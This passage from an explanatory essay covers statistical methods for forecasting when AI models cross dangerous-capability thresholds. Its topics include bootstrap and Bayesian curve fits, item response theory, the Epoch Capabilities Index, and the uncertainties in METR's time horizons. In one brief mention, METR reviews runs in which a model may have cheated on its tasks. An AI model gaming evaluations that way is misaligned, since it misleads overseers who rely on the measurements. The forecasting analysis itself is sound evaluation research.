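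Hesterberg allows an exception for methods whose results jump when the data change slightly, because combining many refits can smooth out the jumps. Random forests, a common machine learning method, rely on this. Fitting a curve to a handful of records is also unstable, as the shifting ceiling of the virology fit showed. With its latest ceiling of 50%, the point fit never reaches 80%, but the median would still be a date if most refits had ceilings comfortably above 80%. When the ceiling is uncertain, the median is the better summary, provided it counts the refits that never cross the threshold and the forecaster also reports their share. When the ceiling is fixed and the two dates still differ, the point fit is the safer choice, and the gap is a reason to check the resampling for faults.

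A Bayesian fit makes assumptions about the ceiling more explicit. The forecaster states a prior for each parameter and gets a probability that the frontier will have crossed the threshold by any given date, and a probability that it never will. Suppose the scores in the two-score example give no information about the ceiling. A forecaster who considers every ceiling from 90% to 100% equally likely gets a median crossing in year 2.95 and no chance of "never". One who extends that range down to 85% gets year 3.36 and a one-in-three chance of "never".

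The forecast here depends entirely on the prior, which is the usual objection to Bayesian forecasts, but a bootstrap with the ceiling fixed at 100% makes a much stronger assumption about the ceiling. When priors are stated, readers who disagree can substitute their own and see how the forecast changes. A prior can also keep the range of dates finite by ruling out very small slopes or ceilings close to the threshold. This doesn't contradict Dufour's theorem, because the range no longer has guaranteed coverage for every possible slope and ceiling.

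No form of the bootstrap accounts for the possibility that the forecaster chose the wrong curve. Every refit uses the same formula, so the range contains only dates that this formula can produce. Hesterberg fits a straight line to data that clearly bend, and the refitted lines still cluster around the original line, so the bootstrap shows no bias. The virology fit may have the same fault, since its line passes above the first and last records and below the two in between. With four records that could be chance, but if the bend is real, none of the 252 refits accounts for it, and the narrow range would give the kind of false certainty that Sandberg and colleagues warned about.

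A forecaster's best option is to repeat the whole procedure with each plausible curve and report the results side by side. In the slope example, a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling, current score and current speed of 30 percentage points a year reaches 90% in 2.18 years instead of the logistic curve's 1.83. This shift is larger than the one from resampling the record holder, and refitting only logistic curves would not have revealed it.

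## What does item response theory do differently, and what does it assume?

Each curve so far used data from a single benchmark, and the virology test had only four record scores. Item response theory (IRT) lets a forecaster use much more data. It puts AI models and tests on a common scale, so a result on any benchmark helps estimate a model's ability. Every model tested on the dangerous-capability benchmark also helps estimate how hard that benchmark is, even if the model never held the record. But IRT requires some strong assumptions about the scale.

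### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The most common version describes each task with two parameters. The probability p that an AI model solves a task is

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here θ is the model's latent ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the task's slope, also called its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and the slope sets how fast the chance of success, p, rises with ability. The log-odds of success are a straight line in ability, ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b).

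Suppose four AI models attempt two tasks many times each:

| AI model | Success on task X | Success on task Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | no result |
| B | 73% | 5% |
| C | 88% | 27% |
| D | no result | 88% |

Models A and D have no task in common, but we can still compare them using the table. If we set task X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, each model's ability equals its log-odds of success on X, which is −1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. On task Y, the log-odds are about −3 for B and −1 for C. One unit of ability therefore raises the log-odds on Y by 2, so Y has a slope of 2. Its difficulty is 2.5, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Model D's log-odds on Y are 2, so its ability is one unit higher than Y's difficulty, at 3.5. The formula predicts that D would solve X 97% of the time and that A would solve Y about once in a thousand attempts.

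This is possible because models B and C were tested on both tasks. B's results alone would not have been enough. Its 5% on task Y fits a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 4, which would put D's ability at 6, but it also fits a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2, which would put D's ability at 2.7.

The values for task X were arbitrary, but some values had to be chosen because the predictions depend only on a(θ − b). Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. An IRT scale therefore needs two fixed points, much as the Celsius scale needs the freezing and boiling points of water.

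Two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates on this scale. Suppose two tasks have difficulty 0, one with a slope of 1 and the other with a slope of 2. A model that solves only the steeper task gets an estimated ability of 0.42, and a model that solves only the other gets −0.42, though each solved half the tasks. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that people misread results when nobody tells them which of the two meanings of capability is in use.

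### The Rosetta Stone paper and the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Its formula is the one above, with a benchmark in place of the task and the model's average score in place of the probability. It uses averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data.

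The dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. It included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Software then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores, plus a small penalty on large values. Without the penalty, a model with perfect scores on all its tests would have infinite ability, because the fit would keep improving as its ability rose. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

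Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model to make its uncertainty estimates more reliable.

Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability had risen by 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the model 100 times, the median rate was 0.54. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

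They also checked the scale against METR's time horizons, which they had not used to build it. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Their conversion formula implies that the horizon doubles about every four months.

Extending the trend to October 2028 gave an ability of about 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, since a 40-hour week would not match the formula. Seventeen such weeks equal almost a year and a half of full-time human work, far longer than any task the conversion was based on.

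As a test, the researchers pretended it was September 2024 and forecast the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just after that date. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, so the small error is encouraging, but this is only one test over one year.

A shared scale might also reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which ability started to grow twice as fast, fitted a line with one bend, and raised an alarm if the later slope was at least double the earlier one. With moderate noise, the alarm came within two to three months, but it went off in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise a 10% prior probability of acceleration to only about 23%. The researchers recommend using the test as a prompt for further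 investigation.

On the real data, the line's slope rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the alarm threshold. METR's time horizons also began growing faster at around that time, which supports the finding. But more than half of the 38 benchmarks date from 2024 or later, and many of them test coding or multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The new tests may therefore account for part of the increase.

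### From ability to a crossing date

To forecast a dangerous benchmark, the forecaster extends the ability trend and then converts ability into a score. Suppose frontier ability rises in a straight line, θ(t) = θ0 + gt, and the benchmark has slope a and difficulty b. The predicted score is

y(t) = σ(a(θ0 + gt − b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ag(t − t0))), with t0 = (b − θ0) / g

This is the ordinary logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100% and a growth rate of k = ag. Its midpoint is the moment when frontier ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With data from only one benchmark, a forecaster can estimate the product ag but neither factor separately. IRT then gives exactly the same crossing date as a logistic fit, provided both use the same measure of error.

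The gain comes from adding other benchmarks. They supply the pace g, and the dangerous benchmark only has to supply a and b. Three of the virology record holders appear in Ho and colleagues' list of abilities:

| AI model | Estimated ability | Virology score | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 19% | −1.45 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 35% | −0.62 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 44% | −0.24 |

The log-odds lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.63, which crosses zero at an ability of 2.66. A score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so it requires an ability of 2.66 + 1.39 / 1.63, or 3.51. GPT-5 was at 2.65 in August 2025. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier reaches 3.51 in late February 2027, and the 95% interval for the pace gives dates from November 2026 to July 2027. The direct fit to the four virology records gave May 2027.

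This range is much narrower than the direct fit's, which ran from May 2026 to September 2033 at 90% confidence, but the comparison makes IRT look more precise than it is. The narrow range treats the slope and difficulty as known, though both are estimates from three models. It also uses abilities for o1 and o3 at their highest reasoning settings, which may not match the settings in the virology test. A proper forecast would use all ten models with virology scores and include the uncertainty in their abilities when estimating the date. Pimpale and colleagues tested two-step forecasts like this on past data.

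Item response theory also leaves the ceiling problem unsolved. The two-parameter formula assumes that a sufficiently able model answers every question correctly. Multiplying the formula by a ceiling L removes that assumption, but the forecaster then has to estimate L. Refitting the three virology scores with a ceiling of 90% moves the forecast date for reaching 80% from February to August 2027, and the predicted score never reaches 90%.

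Epoch AI had to choose ceilings when it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the index for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It set CyberGym's ceiling at 95% because about 5% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague. It set ExploitGym's at 65% because that benchmark's creators thought only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities could be exploited in the required way.

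The choice of ceiling can matter a great deal when scores are close to it. A score of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.4 if the ceiling is 100%, and 2.5 if it is 65%. But Epoch AI found that any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* rules out extrapolating long-term trends from its cyber index, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The cyber index can show that one model is ahead of the others, but not whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability.

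The ability trend could also have a ceiling. The ECI scale has no maximum, but AI progress could still slow down. In the levelling curve that Moss fitted to METR's data, ability itself approaches a limit. Pooling benchmarks gives a better estimate of the past pace but doesn't show how long that pace will last.

### Which tasks carry information

IRT also shows which results are worth having. Near a given ability, raising θ by a small amount raises the chance of success by ap(1 − p) per unit. The result of one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the square of the effect by this variance gives the Fisher information, as it did for the ceiling:

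I = a²p(1 − p)

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) explains that a task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a one-half probability of solving it. The information is a²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success and a is the task's discrimination, which measures how sharply p rises with ability. This equals 0.25a² when p is one half, but only 0.0196a², about 13 times less, for a task that the model solves 98% or 2% of the time.

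Information adds up over independent tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is at least one over the square root of the total information. On a test with 322 equally hard questions, each with a slope of 1, the standard error is 0.11 logits at a score of 50% and 0.40 logits at 98%. If frontier ability rises by 0.90 logits a year, as it did on the virology test, those errors correspond to about six weeks and five months of progress.

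A model's answers to the most informative questions can predict its performance on the rest. Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. After a new model had answered 16 well-chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, similarly reports that 1 to 3% of the questions are enough to predict performance.

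Testing each new model on a few dozen questions would take little work and could help with the stale records on TakeOverBench. But the choice of questions depends on how earlier models answered them. A new kind of model might find different questions hard, and Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis.

### Tying difficulty to human time

An ability of 3.5 has no obvious meaning outside the scale. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such numbers meaningful by linking each task's difficulty to the time a person needs for it. METR's closely related time-horizon method fixes difficulty in advance from measured human times. BRIDGE instead estimates difficulty from the AI models' successes and failures, then relates those estimates to human times.

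The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to individual tasks from METR's collection and four other benchmarks. For 170 METR tasks with known human times, they plotted the logarithm of the time against the estimated difficulty. A straight line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. They could then use this line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed.

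They checked this on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for which the fastest human solving times are public. For 92.3% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and double the true time. The test left out every task that no AI model had solved, because the data put no upper limit on how hard those tasks are, even though they matter most for forecasting dangerous capabilities.

Liu and colleagues found that the frontier time horizon doubles about every six months. This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, because the calibration uses METR's tasks and human times, although Liu and colleagues regard it as independent. BRIDGE also gives its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of roughly two hours, while METR's estimate is 4 hours 49 minutes. At one doubling every six months, that gap shifts a crossing date by over seven months.

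The straight line may also be too simple. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range a small change in difficulty would correspond to a large change in human time. A straight line over the whole range averages this out.

### One ability or several?

Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, while Epoch AI's index at the time had Gemini 3 Pro on top. They suspect that the rankings differ because the two methods use different benchmarks. If AI models had only one ability, the choice of benchmarks would not matter much.

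Ho and colleagues looked at where their formula made its largest errors. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI had earlier analysed much the same data and found a general component and a second one, "Claudiness", which combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

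The general component is weaker when the tests are long tasks for AI agents. *Messier* (2026) estimated the abilities of 55 models separately in five areas, including programming and office work. The best single summary number accounted for 54.8% of the variation between models, and it took three to reach 80%.

Even a strong general component can mislead a forecaster who cares only about frontier models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that tests correlate only when the test-takers vary enough. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 1 across all AI models, and each specific skill adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. Scores on two benchmarks then correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. Among frontier models, whose general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation is 0.2² / (0.2²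 + 0.3²), or 0.31. A skill that is 0.3 units ahead of general ability, which is about the size of Claude Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity, also reaches its threshold more than six months earlier than general ability would suggest, at a growth rate of 0.55 units a year.

The obvious remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model, and there is good evidence that this improves predictions. Krumdick and colleagues predicted performance on unseen tasks better when they combined a general ability with several narrower ones than when they used only one ability.

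But several abilities are harder to estimate than one. The formula takes a weighted sum of the abilities for each task, so rotating the ability axes and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. With sparse data, the researchers' prior assumptions largely determine which axis counts as, say, scientific knowledge, and the forecast date for crossing a threshold on that axis would depend on the same assumptions.

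A model that adds abilities together, which psychometricians call compensatory, also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That seems wrong for some dangers, because someone who plans an experiment perfectly but can't carry it out still can't make a weapon. Multiplying the chances of success for each ability would represent this better, but it would make the model harder to fit.

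Ho and colleagues accept that AI capabilities can't really be reduced to one number, but they defend the simplest version of the model because it predicts well. It explained on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Dangerous-capability benchmarks often have fewer scores than that, and most of the Cybench scores in the study's data were clustered near the bottom of the scale.

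### Few test-takers, and related ones

Psychometricians developed IRT for exams that thousands of people take, but AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and results from only a few dozen models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the estimates by comparing four estimation tools on simulated results from 18,000 conditions resembling six well-known benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question-level estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

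*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues' fits recovered the properties of individual questions poorly with 30 test-takers. Jiang and colleagues advise generating artificial results from one's own fitted model, refitting the model to those results, and checking whether the original parameters come back. Any forecaster can run this check before trusting a difficulty estimate.

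The warning applies less directly to the ECI, because it has more AI models than benchmarks and uses average scores, which are much less noisy than single answers. But a forecast needs the slope and difficulty of one particular benchmark, and only ten models had virology scores. If a new benchmark is so hard that nearly all models score close to zero, its difficulty is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate difficulty in that case, which would make the forecast crossing date too late.

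Many of the AI models tested are also closely related, and models from one company tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose 80 models come in 16 families of five, and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 80 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 27 independent models. *Searching for “Harmful Refusal”* (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of 81 AI models on a safety benchmark. It treats this dependence as an unsolved problem and says that good predictions alone do not resolve it.

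The choice of published scores can also bias the estimates. A developer can make its model look more able than it is by reporting only the benchmarks on which the model did unusually well. Reporting only easy benchmarks doesn't have this effect, because the fit accounts for difficulty. Suppose scores scatter around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a developer publishes the four of its eight scores that are highest relative to prediction. Those four will be about 7 points above prediction on average.

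Epoch AI acknowledges this risk. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that the large developers report with those they don't. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so this is not clear evidence of gaming. However, the test was not very sensitive with only 19 benchmarks, and averaging over all developers could hide a few who are highly selective.

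### Does a unit of ability mean the same everywhere?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is the hardest claim to defend, because the equal steps come from the formula. The difference in ability between a score of 50% and one of 90% depends on the logistic function, and a different function would give a different gap.

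Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped-linear version, in which the score rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 100%, then stays there. It fit about as well as the logistic version, with a typical error of 9.7 percentage points against 9.9, and did similarly well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. But the two versions differ in how much ability a given gain in score requires. Compared with going from 50% to 90%, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more ability on the logistic scale and less than a quarter as much on the clipped-linear scale.

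This affects crossing dates even when only one benchmark is involved. Take the earlier example of a frontier score of 20% in year 0 and 50% in year 1, and suppose that ability rises steadily:

| Threshold score | Crossing with the logistic formula | Crossing with the clipped-linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | year 2.00 | year 2.00 |
| 90% | year 2.58 | year 2.33 |
| 99% | year 4.31 | year 2.63 |

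Both versions assume a ceiling of 100% and pass through the same two scores. Their forecasts for reaching 80% match, but their forecasts for 99% are 20 months apart. The assumption on which they differ, like the choice of ceiling, matters most for thresholds near the top.

The same objection applies to claims about the pace of progress. Replacing every ability θ with exp(θ), and rewriting the formula to match, would leave all the predicted scores the same but turn steady growth into exponential growth. Benchmark results can establish that one model is more able than another, but comparing the sizes of two such gaps requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness.

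A forecaster can accept most of this and still use the scale. Predicting a benchmark score requires that ability has risen in a straight line on the chosen scale and will continue to, which can be checked against each new model. The scale's steps don't have to be equal in any deeper sense. Epoch AI also concedes that things people care about need not be linear in the index. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

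## What happens when the best models outrun the hardest tasks?

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon has a maximum, but tasks that a model nearly always solves give little information about its ability. In 2026, METR began to run out of harder ones. METR publishes much of its data and methods, so outsiders can see how the error bars grew and which analysis choices began to matter.

### METR's model and its error bars

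METR estimates time horizons with a formula much like the one for IRT:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that an AI model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the AI model's time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR can fit each AI model's curve without using any other model's results, because log t fixes each task's difficulty in advance and the slope varies by AI model, not by task.

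The data are passes and failures on 228 tasks, which fall into 79 families of similar tasks. Each AI model usually attempts each task six to eight times. A task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with only one.

The same curve gives the task length for any success rate p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the expression in brackets is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6 (using natural logarithms). This shallow curve predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks and still 37% on 30-hour tasks, which are about the longest METR has.

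METR computes its error bars with a three-stage bootstrap. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. Drawing only attempts would make the results look far more certain than they are, because an AI model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. Eight attempts at one task are therefore much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of eight tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts agreed in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

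### Running out of long tasks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a central figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and the times humans need to complete them are more often guesses.

The top of that interval is more than double the length of the longest task, so it depends entirely on extending the curve beyond the tasks. If a resample leaves out several task families that the model failed, few failures remain to pull the curve down, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. The interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even if the time horizon doubled every four months. It also contains TakeOverBench's 40-hour mark, so the data could not rule out that a model released in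 February had already crossed it.

METR had tried to stay ahead of the models by adding longer tasks. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a January update raised the number of tasks taking at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But by May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

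Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's time horizon reliably. Suppose a model would solve half of all 16-hour tasks, and gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. There is a 38% chance that it solves either at most one of the five, which would suggest a horizon well below 16 hours, or at least four, which would suggest a horizon well above it.

### Twelve hours, or eight, or five

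When the data no longer constrain the upper part of the curve, the result depends more on the formula. METR's Alexander Barry examined this in a March 2026 note, after METR found a mistake in its own analysis.

The fitting software had penalized β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong AI model's horizon, so a shallower curve through its successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the shallower curve shortens the estimated horizon instead. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert.

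Barry then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Some kept the logistic shape but gave all AI models the same slope, or assumed that models fail even trivial tasks once in 200 attempts. Others used curves with thicker tails or followed the data without a fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon about 1.5-fold, usually lowering it, and the 80% horizon about twofold.

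One reason is that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When Barry altered the results so that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

This odd result comes from how the curve is fitted. The curve for the altered results has a slope of roughly 0.95 and predicts that the model will pass a one-minute task 99.7% of the time. A single failure on such a task would lower the log-likelihood by about 6.0. On the original curve, which predicts 98% success, it would lower it by only 3.9. A few careless failures on short tasks therefore favour the original, shallower curve. The two curves cross at tasks of between five and six hours, where both predict about 60% success. Beyond that point,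 the shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so failures on one-minute tasks can add three hours to the model's estimated horizon.

To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the results on it. The version with a single slope for all AI models did best on both measures of error, apparently because a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8.3 hours. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with twelve measures, and the shared slope did better on eleven. These results are a fairly good reason to prefer 8.3 hours to 12, but most of the held-out tasks were much shorter than either figure, so a method could predict them well and still be wrong about longer ones.

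The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, and leaving them out usually moves a 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the suite are all public. Claude Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed it. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

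Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making code run better. Barry concludes that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. He regards the mix of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

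### How long is a 20-hour task?

METR's formula treats the human time t as exact, although METR estimates it by averaging (using the geometric mean) the times of people who completed the task, typically from about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or no valid times were available, so METR used an expert's estimate.

Barry calculated that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts would narrow the first range to a factor of about 1.6, but a single estimate can't be averaged. The errors also don't cancel out at the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. This inflates the horizons of models that solve them.

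To see how much, Barry used a technique called SIMEX. It adds extra noise to the task lengths on purpose, records how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extrapolates backwards to a world without noise. The correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. It barely changed the estimate from the single-slope model, so the two methods ended up close together:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
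|---|---|
| METR's standard model | 12.0 hours |
| Passing all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all AI models | 8.3 hours |
| One slope, corrected for noise | 7.9 hours |
| Standard model, corrected for noise | 7.6 hours |
| Standard model, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

The last figure matches the bottom of the published interval. The correction is very uncertain, since adding a similar amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry thinks anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction is possible. A cruder test, which cut every recorded task length above eight hours to exactly eight, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. Some models' horizons still exceeded eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated task lengths don't fully explain the long horizons.

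Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, and people who would have needed much longer may have given up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Combining that increase with Barry's reduction of about a third would leave the estimate close to where it started, but this is only a guess because the two analyses model human times differently.

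The pace of growth is much better established. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is c times too long, then log t is too high by log c for every task, and every log h rises by the same amount. This shifts the whole trend upward but leaves its slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged.

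A crossing date depends on the height of the trend as well as its slope. A factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by almost five months if the horizon doubles every four months. An error that grows with task length could also change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the trend is steeper than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

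### The update of November 2026

METR added longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR thinks some of the new tasks would take a person far longer than anything in the old suite, and some are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

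The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises coverage by The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. It also fits the earlier estimates reasonably well, since at that pace a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 40 hours in August.

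However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and some will fail. If the new estimates are about as accurate as the old ones, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four. Random errors partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate week-long projects would not. The long tasks therefore reduce the uncertainty about whether models can do them, but leave more uncertainty about how long they take people.

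Tasks that call for judgment raise a different problem, because no program can grade them. In one, AI models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend, so METR can report that models are improving at them but can't predict when they will be good enough.

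Measuring a model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons more than triple during a six-month gap in the record.

### Converting the ECI into hours

Where METR has no usable measurement, forecasters can estimate a horizon from a model's ECI score. Some of the benchmarks behind that score remain hard for models that have outgrown METR's tasks. The forecaster takes the AI models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon, and fits a line:

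log₂ h = c + E/d

Here E is the ECI score, c is a constant and d is the number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a horizon of 137 minutes. With d at 5, roughly its value when the ECI launched, a model that scores 165 is three doublings ahead of GPT-5, with a horizon of about 18 hours. If d is 4, the horizon is 31 hours, and if d is 6, it is 13 hours. The choice of d hardly matters for models that score near GPT-5, but the error grows with every point above that, and the method is only needed for models that score well above GPT-5.

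Individual models also fall above or below the line, which left 15% of the variation unexplained in the Rosetta Stone study. If the horizons in such a sample have a standard deviation of two doublings, the typical error for a single model is 2 × √0.15, or 0.77 doublings, which is a factor of 1.7 before any extrapolation.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic problem with extending METR's own scale. They see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks will follow the roughly straight line that connects difficulty and human time in the current suite. Beyond a day, the line might flatten, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become steeper. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons will grow quickly while ability rises only a little, and a conversion based on older models will underestimate horizons. If the longer tasks bring new kinds of difficulty,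 the conversion will overestimate them.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's hours may be more of an ability scale than they appear. Rescaled abilities from their own IRT model explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's published figures were closer to those abilities than to Nguyen and Fithian's improved estimates of the horizons. Converting an ECI score into METR's hours may therefore be a fairly sound way to compare two measures of ability, but reading the result as the length of a real job requires a further assumption.

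### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues that this further step fails badly. Naam compared horizons converted from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI work inside the companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

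Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The direction of the gap is probably right. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. But the size of the gap depends on several differences between the two sides of the comparison.

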